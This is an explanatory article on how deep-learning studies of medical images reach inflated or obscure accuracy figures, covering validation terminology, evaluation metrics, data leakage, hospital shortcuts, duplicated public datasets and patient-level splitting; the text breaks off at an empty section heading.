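# Reporting and validation failures in deep-learning studies of medical images

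## How a study of medical images arrives at an accuracy figure

Deep learning is a method of building software from examples. A programmer sets up a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then changes the parameters until the network's output matches the answers supplied with the examples. Researchers have applied deep learning to most kinds of medical image, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides, and photographs of the skin or retina. Their papers usually lead with one figure, such as 96% accuracy.

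A study's accuracy figure can mislead if the researchers tested the network in a flawed way (a validation failure) or left details of the test out of the paper (a reporting failure).

### From scans to a figure

*Multidimensional Deep Learning Reduces False-Positives in the Automated Detection of Cerebral Aneurysms* describes a network that detects aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on a type of MRI scan that shows blood vessels. The researchers had 559 examinations from three hospitals. They randomly selected 20% of the patients and set aside those patients' 111 examinations. They used the other 448 to build the network, with a fifth of those used only to monitor training.

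Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, describe the three standard steps in developing a deep-learning network for medical images: training, tuning and testing.

During training, the network gives each scan a score, typically between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The training algorithm compares the score with the correct answer, which usually comes from a specialist or a laboratory result, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It goes through the whole training set many times, and each pass is called an epoch.

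Tuning covers the choices that training leaves open, such as how many layers the network has, how much each training step changes the parameters, and at which epoch to stop. Researchers train several versions and compare them on a separate group of images, the tuning set. These images never change a parameter directly, but researchers use them to choose which version to keep, so that version's score on them tends to overstate how well it performs on new images.

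The researchers run the finished network on the images they set aside, the test set, and count its mistakes. The statistician Brian Ripley set out the rule in a 1996 textbook: the test set is "used only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier" (quoted in Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024, *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*). If the researchers look at the test result, change something and test again, they are using the test set as a second tuning set.

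The 111 aneurysm examinations came from the same pool as the training data, so this was an internal test. The researchers also ran two external validations, in which the test hospital had supplied no training data. They trained the network afresh on hospitals A and C and tested it on 120 examinations from B, then trained on A and B and tested on 112 from C. An internal test estimates how the network would perform on further patients from the same source, but only an external test gives evidence about its performance at a different hospital, which Kim and colleagues note tends to be lower.

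A team with few patients may be unwilling to set aside a fifth of them for testing, and the usual alternative is cross-validation. With 100 patients and five "folds", the team forms five groups of 20, trains a network on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats the process until each group has been the test set once. The published figure is the average of the five results. Every patient is used for testing, and no network is tested on a patient it was trained on. However, the average describes five slightly different networks, and if the team also uses it to choose the settings, the folds have served as a tuning set and no separate test remains. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings within each training portion, but it is rare. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, found cross-validation with folds in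 about half of its studies and a single fixed split in 80, but the nested form in only 11.

### What the figure measures

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the network's score, between 0 and 1, into a diagnosis. The network flags patients who score above it as diseased, and most of the common measures depend on where it is set. The first three rows below use a hypothetical test set of 200 patients, 40 of whom have the disease.

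| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the network flags | 34 of 40 flagged: 85% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy cases that the network clears | 152 of 160 cleared: 95% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the network gets right | 34 + 152 of 200 right: 93% |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one | Diseased cases score 0.9 and 0.4, healthy ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; the diseased case is higher in 5 of 6 pairs: 0.83 |
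| Dice score | Twice the overlap of two outlines, divided by the sum of their areas | A radiologist marks 100 pixels, the network 80, and 72 coincide: 144/180 = 0.80 |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. Erickson and Kitamura (2021), in *Magician's Corner*, show the same effect on 10,200 chest radiographs, where pneumonia was rare enough that labeling every image normal gave a high accuracy.

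Sensitivity and specificity do not have this weakness, but they don't show how many of a network's alarms are correct. In the example above, the network flags 42 patients and is right about 34 of them, or 81%. Suppose the same network, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 85 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct. A reader therefore needs to know how common the disease was in the test set, and Erickson and Kitamura recommend publishing that number next to the others.

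The AUC needs no threshold and runs from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1 for perfect ranking, so it is useful for comparing networks. It does not show how many patients a clinic would miss at a particular threshold. The underlying score is also not necessarily a probability. In Erickson and Kitamura's example, a score of 0.6 corresponded to an actual chance of pneumonia of about 0.2.

The Dice score applies to segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion rather than naming a disease. *A comparative study of 2D image segmentation algorithms for traumatic brain lesions* (2020) gives it as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels inside both outlines, FP the number that only the network marked, and FN the number that only the human marked. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing measures, lists "F1 score" as another name for it. It lists intersection over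 union as a separate measure, which divides the overlap by the total area that the two outlines cover. For the outlines in the table, this is 72/108, or 0.67. If a paper reports only an "overlap" of 0.80, readers can't tell which of the two measures was used.

### Why only unseen patients measure ability

These measures mean little when computed on the training images, because a large network can memorize those images. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to tell plus signs from circles using 12 noisy training images, and ended with 100% accuracy on those 12 and 72.7% on 150 others. The error on the 150 fell until epoch 277 and then rose until training ended at epoch 400, while the error on the 12 kept shrinking towards zero. This is overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training images by learning their accidental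 details but gets worse on other images.

Networks can memorise far more than a dozen images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that there was no pattern linking photographs to labels. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but only 9.78% on new ones, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% on the training photographs and 85.75% on new ones. Training accuracy was the same in both cases, so it did not show whether the network had learned anything that would help it classify new photographs.

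Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples, each made of *d* numbers. For 500 greyscale scans of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 51,176 parameters. The networks used in practice are far bigger. In *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026), ResNet18 had 11.3 million parameters and ResNet101 had 43.0 million.

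A network's number of parameters is little evidence by itself that it has memorised its training images, which has to be judged from its test results. The larger of those two networks did somewhat worse on the test set (92.17% against 94.00%), but the comparison describes the overfitting as mild, and VGG16, another large network, showed hardly any.

A network's confidence in its predictions can't replace a test of their accuracy. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels. As training went on, the networks grew more confident about new images and disagreed with one another more, while their accuracy stayed near chance.

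Deep networks can fit wrong labels on medical images. In a 2019 skin-lesion experiment, *Robust Learning at Noisy Labeled Medical Images*, the training error fell to zero even when 40% of the labels were wrong. One patient also often supplies many images, which resemble each other. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) gave patients random diagnoses and still got about 96% accuracy when slices of the same brains appeared in both the training and test sets, compared with 50% on new patients. This is data leakage, which occurs when information about the test set gets into training.

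Testing a model on patients whose older records it trained on may distort its accuracy figure, even if the test scans were taken years later. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and health records from patients with repeat visits. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given patient's older records, and the researchers compared their predictions on that patient's later records with those of the other models. The average difference was small, but the difference exceeded 70 percentage points for some records, and an effect was still detectable in the electrocardiograms after more than 25 years. Models that had trained on a patient's older records had higher sensitivity and specificity when the patient's health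 had not changed, but were more likely to miss a new condition.

Knolle and colleagues simulated the clinical use and found a modest number of additional missed diagnoses. The finding still matters to anyone reading an accuracy figure, because it shows that a clean test requires new patients, not just new images of patients in the training set.

### Inflation and obscurity

An accuracy figure is inflated when it is higher than the network would achieve on new patients of the kind the paper describes. It is obscure when the paper omits information readers need to judge it. A figure can have either fault without the other. A team may put slices of the same brain in both the training and test sets and say so, which makes the figure too high but lets an alert reader discount it. Another team may keep the patients in the two sets separate but forget to report it, so the figure is sound but readers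 can't tell. Many papers probably have both faults, though the missing information makes them hard to count.

Yagis and colleagues sorted earlier brain-MRI studies by whether leakage had occurred. They found nine clear cases and nine suspected ones. Two more studies, with accuracies of 99.30% and 97.58%, gave too little information to decide. In one of the clear cases, the source code that the team had released with its paper helped to confirm the leak, so released code can help readers identify an inflated figure as well as confirm a good one.

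Studies can omit very basic information. *Application and performance of deep learning models for the automated diagnosis*, a December 2025 review of networks that detect narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck, tabulates ten studies. The reviewers could not report the number of images for four of them, or how the researchers had divided the data in a fifth study.

Correcting an inflated accuracy figure requires a new experiment, while clarifying an obscure one may take only another sentence in the methods section, if the team kept its records.

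### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validated" can make an accuracy figure ambiguous. Suppose a paper states that a network was "validated on 500 images" with 93% accuracy. To a doctor, this probably means that the researchers finished the network and then tested it on 500 fresh images. To a machine-learning engineer, the "validation set" is the tuning set, so the same sentence means that the researchers used the 500 images to choose among versions of the network and still have to test the chosen version on fresh images.

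Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a set of images, then reporting that score as its accuracy, tends to inflate the figure. If each of 40 versions would get 90% of new images right, chance would typically shift each score on a set of 500 images by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction (the standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1/500)), and the best of 40 independent scores would be near 93%. The inflation would be smaller in practice because real versions share many of their mistakes.

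Kim and colleagues measured how often each meaning of "validation" occurs. They took the studies cited in two systematic reviews of diagnostic imaging, kept the 201 deep-learning papers that used "validation" or "validate" to describe a step in model development, and read them in full.

| Meaning of "validation" | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning alone | 118 | 58.7% |
| Testing alone | 74 | 36.8% |
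| Both | 9 | 4.5% |

The type of journal does not indicate which sense of "validation" a paper uses, since the word meant tuning alone in 58.8% of the papers in medical journals and 58.3% of those in other journals. Papers in journals with a higher impact factor used the medical sense more often, but the association was weak.

More worryingly, 68 of the 201 papers (33.8%) had no held-out test data. Twenty of those 68 used "validation" to mean only testing, so even a reader who understood the word correctly would have been wrong to assume that the researchers had held back any images.

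These figures are dated, since 150 of the papers are from 2018. Kim and colleagues also left "cross-validation" out of their count and did not examine whether readers were actually confused. Confusion was certainly possible. Walston and colleagues point to a well-known 2016 study of diabetic eye disease by Gulshan and others, which called its test set the "validation set". A later team that tried to reproduce the work used the same term for the tuning data and had to tell its readers about the difference in meaning.

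The field still has not agreed on what "validation" means. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a 2023 guideline, defines the validation set as the data for tuning. The updated *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024), discourages the word and prefers "internal testing" and "external testing". By contrast, a 2025 tutorial, *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, keeps "external validation" and considers "testing" the less relevant term in medicine. Papers from 2026 still use the word for both tuning and testing. In *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification*, the validation set guided the tuning, whereas in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of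 studies on an eye cancer, "internal validation" includes tests on held-out patients.

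## Assembling and describing the dataset

Researchers take their images from a hospital archive, public collections or both. The source determines which patients the accuracy figure applies to. Readers rarely look at the images, so they depend on the paper's description of them.

### What readers need to know

| Detail | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| Number of patients as well as images | Thousands of images may come from a few hundred people |
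| Hospital that supplied the images for each diagnosis | The network may be telling hospitals apart |
| Dates of the scans and of the tests that confirmed the disease | A patient may have fallen ill or recovered between scan and test |
| Scanner, settings and view | Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed, so the network may recognise the view |
| Rules for including and excluding patients | Leaving out blurred or doubtful scans makes the test easier than clinical work |
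| How the labels were made, and by whom | Labels may be wrong, or may come from the same images that the network reads |
| Age, sex, and frequency and severity of disease in each set | The test set may hold easier cases, or different people, from those a clinic sees |

A dataset can contain far more images than patients. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that the 3,064 brain-tumour MRI slices in a popular source came from only 233 patients.

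Labels can also contain errors that an image count does not reveal. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) found that 942 of the 5,318 eye photographs in one public dataset had an identical copy labeled with a different diagnosis.

A good dataset description doesn't have to be long. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, and most of what a reader needs to know about the data fits in a small table.

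| | Indiana University network | Mount Sinai | National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,683 | 12,904 | 30,805 |
| X-rays | 3,807 | 42,396 | 112,120 |
| Years | Not available | 2009–2016 | 1992–2015 |
| Mean age | 49.6 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| Female, where recorded | 57.3% | 44.8% | 43.5% |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1.0% | 34.2% | 1.2% |
| Source of labels | Curators read the radiology reports | Software trained on reports that people had labelled | Software with handwritten rules read the reports |

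The pneumonia row shows why pooling these images is risky. An X-ray from Mount Sinai was almost 30 times as likely to carry the pneumonia label as one from the NIH, so knowing the hospital makes the diagnosis much easier to guess.

### How a network learns the hospital instead of the disease

If a scanner's contrast or a letter printed in the corner of the image predicts the label, a network can reduce its training errors by relying on that feature instead of signs of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. When the shortcut arises because diseased and healthy cases come from different sources, the image source is a confounder, meaning something linked to the diagnosis that is not part of the disease.

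In an invented study of a lung disease, Hospital A, a specialist centre, supplies 900 diseased and 100 healthy patients. Hospital B, a general clinic, supplies 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients. The team sets aside a tenth of each group for testing, so the test set has 90 diseased and 10 healthy patients from A, and 10 diseased and 90 healthy patients from B. Only A's machine prints a small letter on its X-rays.

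A network that detects only the letter would call every patient at hospital A diseased and every patient at hospital B healthy. It would be right about 90 patients from each hospital, or 180 out of 200, giving it 90% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Results split by hospital would show that it raises a false alarm for every healthy patient at A and misses every diseased patient at B. At a third hospital whose machine prints no letter, it would miss every diseased patient. The team properly separated the patients used for training from those used for testing, but this didn't help because the letter appears in both sets.

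Zech and colleagues found much the same thing in real data. They trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

A network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the two hospitals' images apart. The network did have some real skill, since it scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training data, but much less than the pooled score alone would suggest.

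These hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between them. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the network did better on the pooled test than when both had 5%, but it did no better on the data from Indiana.

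A network can respond to a cue as simple as printed text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found one component of a chest X-ray network that reliably responded to annotations in the corner of the image, such as hospital codes.

Shortcuts also occur when all the images come from one source, because treatment leaves traces in the images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains. The AUC was 0.770 on images without drains, which come from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

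### The COVID-19 models

In 2020, hundreds of teams trained software to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. The journal version covers 62 papers. The more detailed counts below are from their 2020 preprint, which covers 61.

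The reviewers searched for papers and preprints that had appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search | 2,212 |
| After removing repeats | 2,150 |
| After reading titles and abstracts | 415 |
| After reading full texts | 319 |
| After checking that the method was well enough described to repeat | 61 |

For the last step, deep-learning papers had to meet eight items from the CLAIM checklist, while papers using older techniques had to reach a minimum score on a different scale. The 258 papers that failed left out too much information. Roberts and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the research, and some of the rejected papers came from leading journals. The figures in these papers were obscure, in the sense used earlier, and nobody could tell whether they were also inflated.

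The 61 remaining papers were clear enough to assess. The reviewers used PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool, and rated 54 papers at high risk of bias in at least one area and the other seven as unclear in at least one. For the choice of patients, they rated 45 papers at high risk and only six at low risk.

Public data caused many of the problems. Thirty-two papers used it, and some of the collections accepted images from anyone without requiring proof that the patient had COVID-19. Images taken from publications probably overrepresented severe or unusual cases, which can be easier to recognise.

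Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a well-known set of pneumonia X-rays, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, notes that the X-rays came from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could score very well by telling adults from small children. A table of ages would have exposed this problem, but 26 of the 37 deep-learning papers in the final group did not describe the patients in each of their sets.

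The reviewers also warned about what they called "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from existing datasets and reissued under a new name. The maker of one combined several collections without noticing that one of them already contained another. One team trained its network on two datasets and then reported external validation on a collection that included both, apparently believing that the test was independent.

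Experiments confirm that the networks could classify X-rays without seeing the disease. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The results were similar to those from whole images. Roberts and colleagues report that the collection each blacked-out image came from could be identified with an AUC of at least 0.92.

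*Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes two more studies with similar findings. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that COVID-19 networks relied on confounders and failed at new hospitals. Pedrosa and colleagues found that performance was high when the training and test images came from the same dataset and much lower when they did not. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested published models on data from several hospitals, and its results contradicted the original papers, many of which had claimed AUCs above 0.90.

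*On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* was somewhat less negative. It covered 463 publications from 2020 and also found that the vast majority were flawed, but it identified 12 that met much higher standards. The two reviews are compatible, because a paper can be far better than its peers and still not be good enough for clinical use.

Researchers could have chosen better data, though little was available. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* cites a review by Garcia and colleagues, which found that only nine of more than 100 COVID-19 X-ray datasets met the criteria for a proper assessment of bias. The nine did not include the most popular datasets, which over 200 peer-reviewed articles had used.

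### Hidden copies in pooled datasets

Researchers have continued to pool datasets since the pandemic because deep learning needs many examples. *Project Imaging-X* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets, found that most were small and limited to one task and one type of image.

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, measured how much these datasets overlap. They gathered about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and gave each scan a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the image. Using matching codes and manual tracing, they found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans, or more than a tenth of the total.

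Copied scans are hard to trace by dataset name. The LiTS liver scans are part of two larger collections, CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and both later went into a third, AbdomenAtlas 1.1. A team that trained on AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and tested on CT-ORG would be testing on its own training scans unless it first removed the overlap.

Two audits from autumn 2026 tried to measure how much such copies inflate results. Both examined a widely used brain-tumour MRI dataset that merges three older ones. Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of its test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, reported 36%.

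Asare and Vangala and colleagues disagree about the effect of copies shared between the training and test sets. Asare trained six networks, which scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test set, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 test images that shared neither copies nor patients with the training set. Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks and saw no drop after removing the copies; the average score rose slightly. One likely reason for the difference is that Vangala and colleagues kept other images of the training patients in the test set, while Asare removed them. The images left in Asare's test set may also have been harder.

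Vangala and colleagues found that nearly all the healthy images in this collection come from one source and the tumour images from others, which is a worse problem than the copies. They built a simple program that used only properties of the file, such as its size, dimensions and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard network that used the images themselves, reached 0.967.

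A high score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise a tumour, although this does not prove that ResNet-50 used a shortcut, because the network had no access to the file properties. Removing duplicates does not fix the problem, so a score that stays high after their removal is no guarantee either. Vangala and colleagues recommend that papers report the result of a file-properties test alongside their accuracy, since the test takes minutes and would have exposed this fault.

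Repackaging may have introduced many of the copies. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports no exact duplicates in the original release of one of the three component datasets.

Checks for duplicate images should compare pixels as well as hashes. Scans of the same body part look alike, which can cause false matches. In a chest X-ray collection with no duplicates, Vangala and colleagues found that a common hash method wrongly flagged 93% of the test images. Hashes also miss some real duplicates, which is why Kirchhoff and colleagues want dataset makers to record origins and known overlaps in a standard file distributed with the data.

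### Altered copies on sharing platforms

Many researchers download medical images from Kaggle or Hugging Face, websites where anyone can upload a dataset, and the uploaded version may differ from the original. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) tracked the ISIC collections of skin-lesion photographs. The official versions took up 38 GB, but in May 2024 Kaggle held 640 related datasets totalling 2.35 TB. Several popular ones, with around 13,000 downloads, omitted the original source or the licence. Some uploads are also mislabelled. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, probably because a heart dataset and a lung dataset share the abbreviation ACDC.

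A more common problem is that uploaders often keep only the images and diagnoses and drop the other information about the patients. Without patient identifiers, later users can't keep all of one person's images in the same set, and without ages they wouldn't notice that they were comparing adults with toddlers. The original datasets can have the same problem. Of the ten heavily cited medical datasets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues checked, only six clearly supplied a patient identifier.

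When a licence is unclear, other teams may not be allowed to obtain or share the data they need to check a result. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) examined the datasets behind imaging competitions and found restrictive licences in 44% of cases and permissive ones in 25%. About a fifth were "pseudo-open"; for example, some data carried an open licence but users still had to apply for access.

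Editors at PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, check each submission and may send it back if the description is incomplete.

### Public data used for the wrong purpose

Even a faithful copy of a dataset can mislead if researchers use it for a purpose its makers did not intend. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Implicit data crimes* for software that speeds up MRI.

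An MRI scanner records a grid of signals, called k-space, from which a computer calculates the picture. Recording the whole grid is slow, so researchers develop methods that rebuild the picture from a fraction of the signals. They ought to develop these methods on raw signals, but few public databases include any. Many teams instead download finished pictures, convert them back into signals, discard most of the signals and measure how well their method restores the picture.

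The scanner's software has already processed the finished pictures. Many scanners enlarge a picture by adding a border of zeros around the measured signals. When the picture is converted back into signals, the real measurements sit in the middle of a larger grid, where the usual sampling patterns keep the most signals. In one test, a pattern that kept 17% of the whole grid kept 38% of the real measurements. A team using that pattern would believe its method worked with far less data than it really had.

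To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways and tested three reconstruction methods, one of them based on deep learning. Enlarging the scans twofold, which is often the default in commercial scanners, lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%. Saving the images as JPEG files also lowered the measured error. In one example, the default compression cut the deep-learning method's error by 30%, although the reconstructions looked much the same. The largest artificial gain in the study was 48%.

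Methods trained on processed data produced worse images when Shimron and colleagues applied them to unprocessed data. The error measure could not reveal this problem because it compared each reconstruction with a reference image that had gone through the same processing. "Data crimes" refers to publishing results obtained this way, usually without knowing about the processing.

These percentages concern image reconstruction and don't apply to networks that diagnose disease, but every team still has reason to report what was done to its images before it received them. In *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025) later studied a related case, in which software fills in missing signals before the data are released. They derived an upper limit on the resulting error for a given sampling pattern.

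### What researchers can describe when they can't share

Hospitals often can't publish scans because of their duty to protect patients, but they can usually still describe the scans. *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* withheld its chest X-rays under hospital policy but published the rest of its study data.

Controlled access is another option. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a collection of more than 220,000 X-ray studies. Access is free to researchers who sign an agreement to publish their code with their results and not to share the data or try to identify anyone.

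Most of the details in the first table of this section are totals, averages or descriptions of a procedure, which a team can publish without releasing any patient's record. The team can give years instead of exact dates and replace patient numbers with arbitrary codes. The brain-tumour slices came with such codes, so Vangala and colleagues could count 233 patients without learning who they were. But if a hospital had only two patients with a rare tumour, their ages and sexes might identify them, and the team should merge them into a larger category.

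Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that patients' age and sex often disappear when someone repackages a dataset for machine learning, rather than when the hospital anonymises it to protect their privacy.

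## Splitting the data by patient

A team must decide which images will train the network and which will test it. The quickest way is an image-level split, which shuffles all the image files and sets a fifth of them aside for testing. If patients have several images each, most patients will have images in both the training and test sets. A patient-level split avoids this by shuffling the patients instead and putting all of each patient's images in the same set.

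Several groups have run the same networks on the same images, splitting the data both by patient and by image. Splitting by image raised accuracy by between almost 0 and 55 percentage points.

### Why two images of one patient are near-copies

An MRI scan of the head is a stack of slices about a millimetre apart. Neighbouring slices show nearly the same folds of brain, at the same angle, with the same blur if the patient moved. Slices can be even closer together in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to image thin layers of tissue such as the retina. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) examined OCT datasets in which neighbouring slices can be about 18 micrometres apart and resemble each other even in their noise.

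Pathology slides cause the same problem in another way. A scanned slide is too large for a network, so researchers cut it into small squares called tiles. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a slide of 67,727 by 47,543 pixels, which has room for about 12,000 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. All of these tiles show the same piece of tissue, stained in one batch and scanned on one scanner.

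A person's two eyes are less alike, but they still have a lot in common. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) list the shared factors: the camera, the lighting, the pigment behind the retina, the twisting of the blood vessels, and the effects of age and blood pressure. Repeat scans show the same anatomy months or years later.

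A network that has trained on one of a patient's images and its label can often label that patient's other images correctly because they look similar, without detecting any disease. Researchers call this identity confounding.

The overlap is almost unavoidable under an image-level split. Suppose that every patient has 20 slices and that each slice has a 20% chance of going into the test set. A test slice is free of overlap only if the patient's other 19 slices are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2^19, or about 5 in 100 trillion. On average, about 15 of those 19 slices are in the training set. With *m* images per patient, the chance of overlap for a test image is 1 − 0.2^(*m* − 1), which is 80% even with only two images per patient.

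Real datasets match the formula's prediction. In the popular brain-tumour collection described earlier, Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to their original source, and 192 of them had another slice of the same patient in the training set. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) used a matching method that also detects mirrored and rotated copies. They traced 917 test images, and 915 came from patients who also had images in the training set.

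### The brain-scan experiment

Yagis and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, on MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls. They kept the eight most informative slices from each scan, by a standard measure, and trained three networks (two variants of VGG16 and a ResNet-18). Half the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the three networks.

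| Dataset | People | Patient-level split | Slice-level split | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 29.7 |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 47.7% | 94.8% | 47.1 |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 49.4% | 95.5% | 46.1 |
| OASIS, small random subsets | 34 | 55.4% | 99.2% | 43.8 |
| OASIS, random diagnoses | 200 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 43.7 |

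The abstract gives increases of 29 to 55 points for the four real datasets. The 55-point increase comes from one network on the Versilia data, where the average increase across the three networks was 46 points.

The Parkinson's rows are the most worrying. The networks did no better than guessing with a patient-level split, so they had learned nothing useful about the disease, yet a slice-level split would have made the same method appear 95% accurate at detecting it.

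The experiment also casts doubt on the 96.25% figure that Hon and Khan reported for Alzheimer's disease using VGG16 on the same 200 people from OASIS. The two VGG16 variants that Yagis and colleagues trained scored 94% and 97% with a slice-level split, but only 66% with a patient-level split.

The size of the gap depends partly on how well the researchers trained their networks. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs overfitted heavily, and better-trained networks might have narrowed the gap by doing better on new patients. They cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues on a larger ADNI sample of 666 people, which still found a gap of up to 21 points. Accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 79% when the data were split by patient and up to 100% when they were split by slice.

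### Why the random-label test is decisive

Someone could defend the slice-level figures by arguing that the network really is better, because an image-level split lets it learn from nearly every patient in the dataset, while a patient-level split withholds some of them entirely. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* compares the two splits on 3,064 tumour images and cautions that changing the split also changes the make-up of the training and test sets, so the difference in score is not purely an effect of recognising patients.

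The random-diagnosis test by Yagis and colleagues, shown in the last row of the table, rebuts this defence. They assigned the same random diagnosis to all of a person's slices. Nothing in a brain scan can predict a random diagnosis for a new person, so no network could be expected to beat 50% on new patients. The score of about 95% under the slice-level split (96% in the abstract) can only have come from matching test slices to training slices of the same people.

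Bussola and colleagues ran the same test on tissue tiles, giving all of a patient's tiles the same random label. They scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On breast tumours the MCC was 0.354 when they split by tile and −0.065 when they split by patient. On heart tissue it was 0.107 and 0.004 respectively. So the networks could also recognise patients from tiles, but much less reliably than from brain slices.

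A clean result on this test is less informative than a bad one. Tampu and colleagues tried using random labels to detect leaks automatically and got only a weak signal (p = 0.071) on a dataset with 92% patient overlap. This may be because they trained the network on random labels but scored it against the true ones, so memorising a patient's random label would not improve its score. The test also can't detect the hospital shortcuts described in the previous section, because shuffling the diagnoses removes the link between hospital and disease.

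### Slides, retinas and repeat scans

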